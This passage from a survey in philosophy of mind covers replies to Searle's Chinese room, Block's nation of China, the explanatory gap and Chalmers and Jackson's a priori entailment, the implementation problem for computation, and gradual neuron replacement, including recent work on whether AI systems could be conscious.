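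Searle's memorisation argument assumes that if a person does not understand something, nothing inside the person can understand it. This does not follow. A computer can simulate a second computer with its own software, and a file that opens on the simulated computer may not open on the one running the simulation. The American philosopher David Cole used similar reasoning to argue that the program could give rise to a mind distinct from the man's. If so, the man's statement in English that he understands no Chinese proves little. But Searle is right that good answers alone don't show that this second mind exists, because whether they are enough is the point in dispute. The systems reply therefore weakens his argument but does not establish that computers understand.

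A convincing conversation would also require far more than the few sheets of paper we easily picture the man shuffling. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or piece of a word. A man doing one of these operations every second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about whether a process of that size involves understanding.

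**The robot reply.** Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer running Schank's program inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle answers that by adding causal relations with the world, these critics concede that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. If he sat in the robot's head in place of the computer, some of his Chinese symbols would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

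In a commentary on Searle's original paper, Fodor agreed that running a program is not sufficient for having thoughts. But he believed that the right causal connections between symbols and things might supply what was missing, and that Searle had shown only that a connection running through a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind. Combining this reply with the systems reply also makes the man's ignorance less important, since the visual areas of a brain do not know where their signals come from either. Functionalists can easily accept all this, because functional definitions already include inputs and outputs, but people who think that the program alone is enough cannot.

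Dennett rejects the claim about syntax and semantics for running programs. He thinks they can have meaning in the way that maps and other tools do, because of how they are used, and that human thoughts have no deeper kind of meaning. Few of Searle's supporters would accept this about their own thoughts, but Dennett also makes a less controversial point. If a device could reproduce everything a brain does and still lack understanding, as Searle allows, then we could equally suppose that the brains of left-handed people only mimic understanding. Asking them wouldn't help, since they would say they understood either way.

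Dennett concludes that Searle's real topic is consciousness. The Chinese room is persuasive because we imagine being the man and notice that the familiar experience of understanding is missing. But a system might process meanings without that experience, as people seem to do when they solve a problem without consciously thinking about it. If Dennett is right, the Chinese room is an awkward test because it mixes a question about meaning with one about experience.

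### Block's nation of China

Block aims his thought experiments more directly at experience. In one, he imagines a body that looks human but has a group of little men inside its head. Each is responsible for one square of a machine table that describes a real person. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job, which he rarely has to do, is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and the light for input 17 comes on.

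In a larger version, the government of China agrees to do the same for an hour. About a billion people communicate by two-way radio with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display the current state to everyone. A realistic table would have far more squares than China has people, but the example does not depend on the number. If the right functional organisation is enough for pain, then the whole system should feel pain when the artificial body is damaged, in addition to anything the citizens feel, but Block very much doubts that it would.

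Someone with this doubt could still accept that the system understands Chinese. Its states could keep track of hamburgers and restaurants and lead to sensible answers, and understanding might require nothing more. Block's example would still be a problem, because we could ask whether the system feels anything when someone burns its hand.

Many functionalists accept that the nation of China in Block's thought experiment would feel pain, as he acknowledges in his survey of the debate. They can point out that no single neuron feels pain, and that an intelligent creature that had never met an animal might find it absurd that cells exchanging chemicals could produce it. This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that the nation would feel pain. We also have evidence that brains can produce pain, because each of us has a brain and feels pain,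 and we have no such evidence for nations.

Putnam's rule about bees would exclude the nation because its citizens have minds of their own. Block replied by imagining creatures much smaller than electrons who build spaceships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller who ate food grown in their part of the universe would eventually consist of these ships and their crews. The traveller would notice no change, but Putnam's rule implies that they could no longer feel pain, which would be an odd conclusion.

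Block discusses two requirements that the American philosopher William Lycan proposed to exclude such cases. The states must have the right biological purposes, and their roles must include details of human physiology. Citizens with radios would meet neither requirement. But creatures with a different physiology would fail too, even if they had minds, and functionalism would lose multiple realisability, one of the main reasons for believing it. Block thinks every version of functionalism either credits minds to systems that have none, which he calls liberalism, or denies them to creatures that have them, which he calls chauvinism.

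The nation would also be slow, because a signal crosses a synapse in about a thousandth of a second, while a person takes perhaps a second to answer a radio message. On Dennett's view this could disqualify the nation, since it would react to a burn long after the damage was done. But he cares only about a system's speed relative to its surroundings, so the nation would qualify if events around the artificial body slowed down too. It is hard to see how slowing down a fire could determine whether a system feels pain or feels nothing.

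### Is experience a function?

With a complete and correct machine table for a human being, scientists could show how damage to the skin changes what a person attends to, remembers, says and does. They could also solve what Chalmers calls the easy problems. If pain is nothing more than its functional role, the table would explain why damage hurts as completely as DNA explains the gene. Anything more to pain would remain unexplained.

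The inverted spectrum is an old argument that there is more to an experience than its functional role. Fodor describes two people who both call tomatoes red and grass green, and whose experiences have the same causes and effects, but tomatoes look to one the way grass looks to the other. If this is possible, the role of a colour experience does not determine how the colour looks. Fodor thought in 1981 that functionalists had not answered this argument, and that they had done much better at explaining what thoughts are about.

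Functionalists reply that a difference in how colours look would show up in the person's reactions. Block therefore imagines a change within one person's life. Surgeons insert devices that swap the signals for opposite colours, so that tomatoes look green to the patient. The patient gradually learns to call them red again, and later forgets that they ever looked different. By then the patient functions as before, but tomatoes still look the way grass once did. Block admits that a functionalist can object that tomatoes might come to look red again as the patient's reactions return to normal.

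Armstrong and Lewis accepted that experience is a matter of function because they thought this followed from what words like "pain" mean. Putnam instead compared identifying pain with a functional state to identifying light with electromagnetic radiation. We could ask why light and radiation go together if one merely accompanied the other, but the question doesn't arise because they are the same thing. Putnam thought that identifying pain with a functional state would dispose of the question of why those two go together. But physicists had grounds for identifying light with radiation, because radiation explains what light does. A functional state explains what pain does, but Levine objects that it doesn't explain how pain feels. Dennett denies that anything remains to be explained once we have explained all the functions, and illusionists say that the felt qualities people think are left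 over do not exist.

Chalmers agrees with computational functionalists about which systems have experience but not about why. He thinks any system with the right functional organisation would have experiences like ours, partly because of a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. He regards this connection between organisation and experience as a psychophysical law. A person can therefore believe that the right computer would be conscious and still think that computation leaves the explanatory gap open.

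Judgements about actual machines depend heavily on which kind of organisation is thought to matter. Chandaria and colleagues combined evidence about current language models with different assumptions about how to interpret it and which level of organisation matters for experience. Their illustrative estimates of the chance that such a model has the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to roughly 80 per cent, and they warn that this range shows only how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. To make the comparison, they set aside the question of why any kind of organisation should come with experience.

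## Whether the comparison with water carries over to experience

Searle holds that running a program is never enough for a mind, but that brains produce minds roughly as water molecules produce liquidity. The molecules explain liquidity because liquidity is a way of behaving, so anyone who knows how they move and attract one another can work out that the water is liquid. Experience doesn't seem to consist of structure or behaviour. If it doesn't, someone could know how every part of a brain is arranged and what it does, and still not know whether its owner feels anything.

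### McGinn and Robinson against the comparison

When many water molecules come together, they slide around one another and form a liquid. McGinn objects that neurons together form ganglia and regions such as the hypothalamus, which are "just more complex chunks of brain tissue" and not states of mind. A brain does have some properties that its neurons lack, such as its wrinkled shape, but nobody thinks these properties are the mind. He concludes that Searle has only a placeholder for a theory.

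McGinn claims that no amount of "aggregating and interrelating" neurons will lead to thoughts or sensations. This is doubtful for thoughts. Neurons send one another signals, and groups of them can do things that no single neuron can, such as recognising a face. Computational theorists can at least show how mindless parts could reason if they were connected in the right way. The claim is more plausible for sensations, but McGinn supports it mainly by observing that nobody can see how neurons would produce them.

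Robinson gives a more careful version of the objection in *Searle and Subjectivity*. Given the laws of physics and the properties of H₂O molecules between 0 and 100 °C, water has to run out of a tipped jug, leak through holes and spread into puddles. No science lets us derive pain from a description of neurons in this way, and we have no idea what such a science would look like. Robinson concludes only that we have no reason to believe that pain is related to neurons as liquidity is to molecules, which leaves open that it might be. This is still a problem for Searle, because he claims that it is.

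### Searle's explanation of irreducibility

Searle agrees that nobody can reduce consciousness to something else, but in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he argues that this matters less than people think. The everyday notion of heat once covered both the feeling of warmth and its cause. Physicists redefined heat as the motion of molecules and treated the feeling as one of its effects on us. They could do this because they were interested in the cause. We can't do the same with pain, because how pain feels is what we want to explain. Searle concludes that consciousness is irreducible because of how we choose to define things, not because the world contains an extra ingredient.

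He seems right about how physicists reduced heat, but that account makes his comparison with water less helpful. Scientists could explain wetness completely because they left aside how it feels, just as physicists left aside the feeling of warmth. If we used "pain" to mean a pattern of firing neurons, we would need another word for the hurting, and we would still want to know why the neurons produce it.

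Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expects neuroscience to explain consciousness, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 1994. He argued that physicists left out the feeling of warmth only because they had no adequate theory of the brain. The physics of heat also leaves out the effect of temperature on Peru's gross national product and on the cholesterol in bluebird eggs, and nobody infers that these effects are not physical. This is a good answer to the claim that feelings must be non-physical because physics has left them out, but it gives us little reason to expect a theory of the brain to explain them. We can see roughly how a heatwave might harm Peru's economy by ruining harvests, but we don't have even a rough idea of how brain activity produces the feeling of warmth.

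Churchland also objected to Searle's claim that the brain causes mental states, because in all the scientific examples facts about the small parts also constitute the large-scale property. He compared the claim to a microwave cookbook's explanation that microwaves agitate the molecules in food, which creates friction, which in turn creates heat. The explanation was mistaken because the agitation of the molecules already is the heat. Searle can reply that he too regards pain as a feature of the brain. But if pain consists in the activity of neurons as the solidity of ice consists in bonds between molecules, he still has to explain why we can derive solidity but not pain from the facts about the parts.

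Searle thought that we understand liquidity by picturing both the molecules and the flowing water. We can't picture our own consciousness next to our neurons in the same way, because we would be using consciousness to do the picturing. If we try, we picture only whatever we are conscious of. So even if neurons necessitate pain, we should expect not to see how.

Robinson answers that understanding doesn't depend on picturing or observing things. Nobody observes water molecules, and physicists explain the behaviour of protons by quarks without observing either. We understand water through what we know, for example that something will probably flow if its parts slide easily past one another and nothing holds it in place. We also know what pain is, and we know a good deal about neurons, yet we can't tell "even a fanciful story" in which neurons necessitate pain. If Searle replied that we know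 our pains directly and our neurons only indirectly, he would have to explain why we can't understand a connection between things we know in different ways.

Searle also pointed out that physicists accept that masses attract each other without seeing why they must. Robinson replies that if the mind–body relation is like gravity, we will have to add it to the list of basic forces, which would bring Searle closer to dualism than he wants to be. Another of Searle's examples is a man with his foot caught in a punch press. Nobody can seriously suppose that the man feels no pain, but being certain of this doesn't explain why injuries hurt.

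### Chalmers, Searle and the flying pigs

Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness involves no contradiction, so consciousness must be something further and non-physical. Searle (1997) called this argument invalid in his review of the book, *Consciousness & the Philosophers*. He replied that he could also imagine a world with the same microstructure as ours but different laws of nature, in which pigs fly, and that this wouldn't show that flying is non-physical.

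Chalmers and Searle continued the dispute two months later in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (1997). Chalmers wrote that Searle had reversed the argument, because showing that flying is non-physical would require a world physically identical to ours that lacked flying, not one with flying added. He also wrote that a world with flying pigs would have extra matter several metres above the ground, so it couldn't be physically identical to ours. Searle answered that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it is a physical change too, and that Chalmers had assumed what he set out to prove. He added that the facts of nature, including its laws, imply that a particular brain is conscious, just as they imply that a particular pig can't fly.

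In a further reply on his website, Chalmers wrote that he had assumed only that the two worlds have the same particles, fields and forces and the same laws of microphysics. He thinks one can derive the positions of pigs, the shapes of rocks and the facts about digestion from these alone, but that deriving that a brain is conscious also requires laws linking brains to consciousness. Searle's derivation works only because he counts those linking laws among the laws of nature.

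Chalmers was right about the pigs. Searle himself wrote that to imagine a world without consciousness, we have to imagine a change in the laws by which "physics and biology cause and realize consciousness". If those laws follow from physics, Searle should be able to give some idea of how, and if they don't, they closely resemble Chalmers's psychophysical laws. But Searle was right that "irreducibility by itself is not a proof of property dualism", the view that brains have mental properties that are not physical. To get to dualism, Chalmers needs a further premise, roughly that if everything is physical, one can in principle work out every fact about the world from its microphysics.

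### How to derive the truths about water

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that one can work out the facts about water in this way. Given a complete enough description of the world, someone who had the concept of water could discover by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, that it covers much of the planet and that it boils at 100 °C. The description would entail these truths a priori. It has four parts:

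- P contains all the facts of microphysics, including the basic laws.
- Q contains all the facts about what it is like to be each conscious creature at each moment.
- T adds that nothing exists beyond what P and Q require.
- I tells the person using the description who they are and what time it is, like a "you are here" marker on a map.

T is necessary because P doesn't rule out extra things such as angels. I is necessary because the universe might contain another planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different composition, which philosophers call XYZ. P and Q would describe both planets, but a reader couldn't work out from them which one is home. Chalmers and Jackson include Q because we recognise many things partly by how they look or feel, and because they don't want to assume that physics alone settles facts about experience.

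The derivation for a lake would go roughly as follows:

1. P gives the position, mass and motion of every particle. From these, one can calculate that a hollow in the ground contains a large body of H₂O that flows and keeps its volume. This only changes the scale of the description.
2. P and Q together show what experiences this liquid causes, for example that it looks clear and has almost no taste.
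3. I shows that the liquid is on the reader's own planet, where it also falls as rain and comes out of taps.
4. T rules out any hidden substance that does the same things.
5. Anyone with the concept of water can now conclude that this liquid is water, and therefore that water is H₂O. P also implies that H₂O boils at 100 °C at sea level, so water does too.

No human being could take in that much information. Chalmers and Jackson imagine someone with a supercomputer that stores P and a virtual-reality device that reproduces the experiences in Q. This person could examine one region after another and find out where there was water without further observations.

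Chalmers and Jackson argue that the last step is possible even if nobody can define "water" precisely, because people can apply a concept without being able to define it. They give an example based on the work of the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, yet most people who understand the word "know" can tell that Smith doesn't know it. They can tell even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without much success.

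The derivation takes the facts about experience in Q as given, so it doesn't show that physics entails them. If we tried to derive Q from P, T and I in the same way, the first step would give the structure and activity of every brain. For water, this kind of information is almost enough, because anything with the right composition, behaviour and appearance in the right surroundings counts as water. But something counts as pain only if it hurts, and the argument about water gives us no way to infer hurting from structure and activity. Chalmers and Jackson leave open in this paper whether some other argument could justify that inference.

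### Block and Stalnaker's objections

Chalmers and Jackson were partly replying to Block and Stalnaker, who denied in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999) that microphysics entails even the truths about water a priori. Nobody doubts that water is physical. So if its properties don't follow from microphysics by reasoning alone, we can't conclude that experience is non-physical just because it doesn't follow either. As Polger notes, Chalmers would then lose one of his key arguments against physicalism.

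In one argument, Block and Stalnaker claim that microphysics doesn't entail that heat is molecular motion, because it doesn't rule out "ghost heat". Suppose that molecules move exactly as they do in our world, but some non-physical stuff also does everything we expect heat to do. There would then be two kinds of heat, and it would be false that heat is simply the motion of molecules. Schwarz explains that their general point is that several things can fill the same role, so knowing that H₂O fills the role of water doesn't prove that water is H₂O.

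Chalmers and Jackson respond that T excludes ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker had anticipated this reply and objected that no physics textbook states that nothing else exists. In their view, we reject ghost heat because a world without it is simpler, not because of what we mean by "heat". Chalmers and Jackson accept that we need considerations of simplicity to discover that T is true. They claim only that, given P, Q, T and I, we can work out that heat is molecular motion without further evidence.

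Block and Stalnaker also doubt that this last step depends on concepts alone. When we decide what would count as water in an imaginary case, we may rely on scientific theories and habits that we have absorbed without noticing. After chemists found that jade is two different minerals, people decided that there are two kinds of jade, but it is not obvious that the meaning of "jade" had already settled the question before the discovery.

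In reply, Chalmers and Jackson consider a background belief, such as that the world is simple. We can imagine a world that is not simple and judge what would count as water there. The belief would be false in that world, so it can't justify our judgement. They conclude that experience of the world may have helped to give us our concept of water, but we don't need it as evidence when we apply the concept to a complete description.

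This answers the objection about simplicity fairly well, but the case of jade is harder. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that the decision may have reflected what people already tacitly meant by the word. In other cases, they allow that a meaning was vague and people made it more precise. If they can always choose between these explanations, it is hard to see what evidence about word use could count against them. Other critics question whether understanding a word gives us as much as their argument needs. *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (2011) points out that the argument assumes a particular view of what it takes to have a concept such as water. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that the reader of the description would need principles linking microphysics to everyday things, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for these principles without making their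 position trivial.

### What follows for "pain is brain state B"

Suppose neuroscientists find that people are in pain exactly when their brains are in a certain state, B. They might then say that pain is B, just as water is H₂O. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2023), philosophers who defended such identities saw no more conceptual difficulty in them than in identifying lightning with an electrical discharge.

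Block and Stalnaker think scientists could accept this identity because it is the simplest explanation of the evidence. The alternative is to believe in two things that always occur together and a law that connects them. If pain is B, it has all of B's effects, so Kim's exclusion argument does not apply to it. The question of why B comes with pain no longer arises either, as Putnam said of light and radiation. Block and Stalnaker write that "Identities don't have explanations". Papineau likewise thinks that when we ask how the brain gives rise to experience, we assume that they are two separate things, like fire and smoke, rather than one thing, like H₂O and water.

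Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone could deduce that Twain was Clemens from the fact that a man whose parents named him Samuel Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* as Mark Twain. Scientists could deduce in the same way that genes are made of DNA. If Armstrong and Lewis are right that pain is by definition whatever fills a certain role, scientists could also deduce that pain is B, and no explanatory gap would remain.

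If we can't deduce the identity, we have to accept it without an explanation. Chalmers and Jackson argue that it would then play the same role in our theories as a psychophysical law. We would infer it from correlations and combine it with facts about the brain to predict who is in pain, but we could not explain why it holds. They write that the gap "might be bridged, but it would not be closed". They also argue that a basic regularity in nature that we can't derive from anything else is a fundamental law. If so, "pain is B" would be a law connecting two things, and physicalism would be false.

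Papineau (2003), in *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk*, accepts that one can arguably deduce the facts about water, but denies that everything physical has to be deducible. His example is the statement that Tully, as English writers used to call Cicero, had brown hair. A complete physical description of the world might give the hair colour of everyone who ever lived. But a person can use the name "Tully" without knowing anything that distinguishes him from everyone else, so they might be unable to tell from the description whether the statement was true. Nobody would infer from this that Tully was not physical. Papineau believes that we can also think about a pain without knowing which brain state it is.

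Chalmers and Jackson discuss a similar case. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used "Neptune" to name whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife, as they imagine her, knew only that Neptune was what he was looking for. She could still identify Neptune from a complete description of the world, because that description would include what he was looking for. Someone who knew the name "Tully" could likewise trace its use back to one particular Roman. If physicalists are right, we could trace our talk about pain back to B in the same way. But we could then still wonder why B hurts, whereas someone who had traced the name would no longer wonder whether that Roman was Tully. Papineau agrees that this feeling of mystery is special to the mind, but he thinks it comes from how we think about experience, not from the failure to deduce.

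Even if we accept the requirement that Chalmers and Jackson defend, physicalism may still be true. Papineau reports that Jackson later became a physicalist and still thought that the physical facts must entail all the others. Jackson therefore had to conclude that they entail the facts about experience, which he had once argued against.

Block and Stalnaker are right that scientists can accept an identity before they can derive it. Chemists were confident that water is H₂O long before anyone could calculate its melting point from quantum mechanics. Chalmers and Jackson could answer that chemists had reason to expect such a derivation was possible, and Huxley did say he expected one. Similar evidence might one day justify the claim that pain is B. But that claim would only give us a reason to stop asking Levine's question about why B should hurt, without answering it.

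### Vitalists and the explanation of life

Biologists once saw a similar gap between physics and life. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos, and each cell could develop into a small but complete larva. He later argued that no machine could do this, because a machine cut in half does not become two smaller working machines. He concluded that something non-physical must direct an embryo's growth. Biologists now know that each cell has a full set of genes and that cells develop partly in response to signals from their neighbours. A cell that has lost its neighbour receives different signals and can form a whole larva.

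Defenders of physicalism often suggest that the explanatory gap will close in the same way. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the vitalists' problem was always about functions. They doubted that a physical mechanism could reproduce, grow or repair itself, and that doubt ended when biologists found mechanisms that do these things. Chalmers and Jackson make the same point in terms of concepts, arguing that anything with the right structure and behaviour counts as alive, so facts about physical processes can entail that an organism is alive.

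Chalmers added that vitalists had proposed a vital spirit to explain what living things do, and could drop it when they had a better explanation. Experience, however, is one of the things we are trying to explain. His account of vitalism fits Driesch well, since Driesch was puzzled by something that embryos do.

Dennett answered in 1996 by imagining a vitalist who accepts that biologists will explain growth, reproduction and self-repair, but insists that they will still not have explained life. We would think this person confused, and Dennett believes Chalmers is making the same mistake about consciousness. Chalmers can reply that the vitalist cannot say what has been left out, whereas a person with a toothache can say that it hurts, but Dennett thinks the pain is also a matter of function.

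The history of vitalism is a good reason to distrust our feeling that a physical explanation is impossible. But Driesch could have said what a successful explanation would have to show, namely how half an embryo can grow into a whole larva. Nobody has said as clearly what it would take to explain why a toothache hurts, except those who think explaining its effects would be enough.

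## Whether a simulated mind is a mind, and whether the material matters

Functionalists who think the effects of a toothache are all there is to explain should expect that a computer could have a toothache. If a program simulated a suffering person's brain in enough detail, the machine running it would have internal states with the same pattern of causes and effects as the brain's. Searle objected in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no reason to treat a simulated mind differently.

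### Storms and sums

Some simulations do produce the real thing. When a phone simulates a 1970s pocket calculator and multiplies 17 by 23, its answer of 391 is as good as the original calculator's. Chandaria and colleagues therefore object that Searle's argument assumes consciousness is more like a hurricane than a calculator, which is the point in dispute. The arithmetic example doesn't show that consciousness is more like a calculator, either.

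The disagreement is about how much of a system's detail matters. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) use sorting as an example in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. Bubble sort goes through a list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them. Both methods produce the same list, and each can run on many kinds of hardware. Experience might likewise depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, as being a calculator does. It might also depend on the procedure that connects them, or on physical details that the procedure leaves out, as rain depends on water.

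Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that simulated water can do in its own world much of what real water does in ours, such as dissolving simulated salt and making a simulated body float, although the computer stays dry. This does little to settle whether a simulated mind is a mind, because the simulated body gets wet only in a simulated sense. If it also feels cold only in a simulated sense, perhaps nobody feels anything.

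Kanai and Ma's distinction between duplicating a brain and realising its organisation is more useful. A duplicate would have the same biological material, which no ordinary computer has. But a computer might have the same pattern of internal causes and effects, and if experience depends on that pattern, the lack of biological material wouldn't matter. They defend only this conditional claim, and don't think every simulation is conscious. They think anyone who denies that a particular simulation is conscious should say which relevant feature of the brain it lacks.

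### The clock and the wall

Searle does not accept that even a calculator does arithmetic by itself. He thinks it produces the symbol "4" and its users take the symbol to mean four. This raises a problem about computation in general. If a machine implements a program whenever the sequence of its physical states matches the program's steps, then far too many things implement programs.

Consider two simple automata and a digital clock that runs for four minutes. The first automaton alternates between states A and B. The second goes from A to B to C and then stays in C.

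```
clock reads         12:00    12:01    12:02    12:03
first automaton       A        B        A        B
second automaton      A        B        C        C
```

We can match the clock to the first automaton by counting 12:00 and 12:02 as A, and 12:01 and 12:03 as B. The clock then changes state whenever the automaton does. We can match it to the second automaton by labeling the same readings differently. We could do this for any run of any automaton by writing its successive states next to the clock's successive readings. If we had a list of the states that a computer goes through while simulating a minute of toothache, we could use it to label the readings of a fast enough clock.

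Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, generalised this idea in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. Outside influences such as light and gravity constantly act on an open system such as a rock. Putnam argued that the rock is therefore never in exactly the same overall state twice, so its successive states can serve as the readings of a clock. Searle wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain runs, so if running the right program were enough to have a toothache, the wall would have one.

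### What a machine would have done

The labels on the clock fit only one sequence of events. Suppose a customer puts a nickel into Block's drinks machine every minute. The machine goes through states S1, S2, S1 and S2, and we can label the clock to match. But if the customer had used a dime at 12:01, the machine would have given a drink and a nickel, while the clock would not have responded. In a 1996 reply to Putnam, Chalmers argued that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules in situations that did not arise.

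Chalmers noticed that this requirement is still too weak for automata that take no input. Suppose a clock has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We can assign one dial position to each state in which the automaton could start, and label the clock's readings under that position with the states that would follow. The clock and dial then satisfy every rule in the machine table, even for runs that never happen. Many ordinary objects contain something that changes steadily and something that stays put, so they would still count as implementing far too many automata.

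He therefore added that when a program's state has many parts, such as the values of different variables, each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program requires. A program with ten on–off variables has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and the ten regions have to change correctly from each of them. With a thousand variables, the number of possible states has 302 digits. An object that nobody designed to run such a program has almost no chance of meeting so many conditions, so we can safely conclude that a wall does not run the word processor WordStar.

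Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might give this result. His deeper objection was that physics alone never makes anything a symbol, so a physical process counts as a computation only if someone treats it as one.

The stricter definition also has a problem. The American philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out in 1989 that two machines could go through the same physical activity during a run, even if only one had extra parts that would have responded correctly to different circumstances. By Chalmers's definition, only that machine implements the program. If computation determines experience, parts that do nothing during the run could make the difference between pain and no pain.

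The British computer scientist Mark Bishop developed a similar objection, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose that a robot is conscious because of its program, and that we know in advance what inputs it will receive. We delete the rules it won't need, one at a time. The robot's behaviour doesn't change, and it is hard to believe that deleting unused rules would remove its experience. But if its experience remains, we have no more reason to say that the final robot is running the program than that the labelled clock is, and we must again conclude that walls are conscious. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make this argument part of a broader case against computational theories of mind in *From Maps to Metabolism*.

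Kanai and Ma reply that a mechanism's unused possibilities need not belong to idle parts. Their example is a system with two variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, the new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. In the second run below, an experimenter changes y from 0 to 1 just after the first step.

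```
                      start    step 1    step 2    step 3
input                             0         0         1
x and y, first run     0 1       1 0       0 1       1 1
x and y, second run    0 1       1 1       1 1       1 0
```

The outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1 in the first run and 0, 1, 1, 1 in the second. A recording could reproduce the first series, but it would contain no y for the experimenter to change. In the original system, the part that would have led to a different output also helps produce the actual one, so it isn't idle. The test also distinguishes this system from a circuit that has a separate copy of x and y for every step. To hold y fixed in that circuit, an experimenter would have to fix each copy of y separately.

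This is a good answer to Maudlin for systems in which the same parts handle many different inputs. But Bishop's robot might have a separate rule for each input, and most of those rules really would be idle. Kanai and Ma would then have to accept that whether a robot feels anything could depend on which of these two designs it has. They already hold that such internal differences may matter, but this would surprise anyone who expected experience to depend only on what a system can do.

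### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, builds on Searle's worry about symbols to argue that running a program can never make a machine conscious. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), readers downloaded his paper more than 28,000 times in its first six weeks. He says the paper does not reflect his employer's views.

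Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, points out that the voltages in a chip vary continuously. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, but to treat it as computing, someone has to count a range of voltages as the same symbol. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts changes the chip physically but may not change the computation. Lerchner thinks that only a being with experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, can assign symbols in this way, because he holds that concepts come from experience. Functionalists believe that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. Lerchner's order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation, so he thinks that using computation to explain consciousness is circular.

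His example is a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. People could read the series as a melody, as the same melody played backwards or as stock market prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct. The same problem arises for a single electronic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1 and low means 0. If the meanings are swapped, it computes "or", because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

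In June 2026, Ma and Kanai answered Lerchner in another paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree that labels such as 1 and 0 are arbitrary, but argue that a scientist must also decide where a system ends and which of its states to distinguish, and that these decisions can be wrong. For example, if they imply that changing one part will affect another, an experiment can show that it does not. After making these decisions, the scientist can use a measure such as Hoel's effective information to find the level of detail that best captures how the system's states affect one another.

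However we label the gate, its output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and drops if either input drops. Ma and Kanai believe that if experience is computational, it depends on facts like these. They also require a system's variables to affect one another in an organised way. This excludes a bimetallic strip, which only bends as the temperature changes.

Lerchner argues that identifying a physical state as a "readout" already assigns it a symbol. Bishop and Nasuto support him, adding that the physical facts do not settle where a system's boundaries lie or which states count as different. Ma and Kanai admit that they have no purely physical rule for choosing boundaries. But other sciences have the same problem. Anatomists have to decide where the heart ends and the blood vessels begin, yet hearts pumped blood before anyone made that decision. Lerchner needs to show that computation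 is just a description, but his melody example shows this only for what the symbols mean.

Lerchner also argues that pain in a computer could not cause anything. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Lerchner can reply that in a brain, the pain is part of the physical process. A functionalist can say the same about a computer, so this argument gives no reason to treat brains and computers differently.

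Whoever is right, the explanatory gap remains. Lerchner thinks experience arises directly from certain physical processes, but he does not explain why those processes feel like anything. Ma and Kanai set the gap aside, and in their other paper they say their result does not address the hard problem. Even if we knew exactly which causal structure goes with pain, we could still ask Levine's question about functional state F.

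### Replacing neurons with chips

In his commentary on Searle's 1980 paper, Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that each responded to inputs just as the original cell had. He argued that on Searle's view, which he found astonishing, the person would probably go on speaking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything. What everyone else took to be words would be noises that the circuits caused the person to make.

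Searle later wrote that nobody could know in advance what would happen. The person's mind might carry on unchanged, or the person might stay conscious but become paralysed. He also described a patient who is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. This last case differs slightly from Pylyshyn's, because a silent thought such as "I'm going blind" would have its own causes and effects. If the chips preserve all the causal relations among the patient's mental states, he cannot have a new thought of this kind.

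Chalmers developed this point into an argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have the same functional organisation as a person, down to the level of single neurons, and feel nothing.
2. We can then imagine a series of systems between the person and the silicon system, each with one more chip in place of a neuron. They all have the same organisation, so they all behave alike and make the same judgements.
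3. Somewhere in the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron destroys a rich conscious life. We know of no other law of nature that works like this.
5. If it disappears gradually, there is someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, whose experiences have faded. At a basketball game, the bright red uniforms look pale pink to him. But he says and judges that they are bright red, because his organisation is the same as before.
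6. Joe is awake, attentive and reasonable, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible.
7. The silicon system therefore probably does have experiences.

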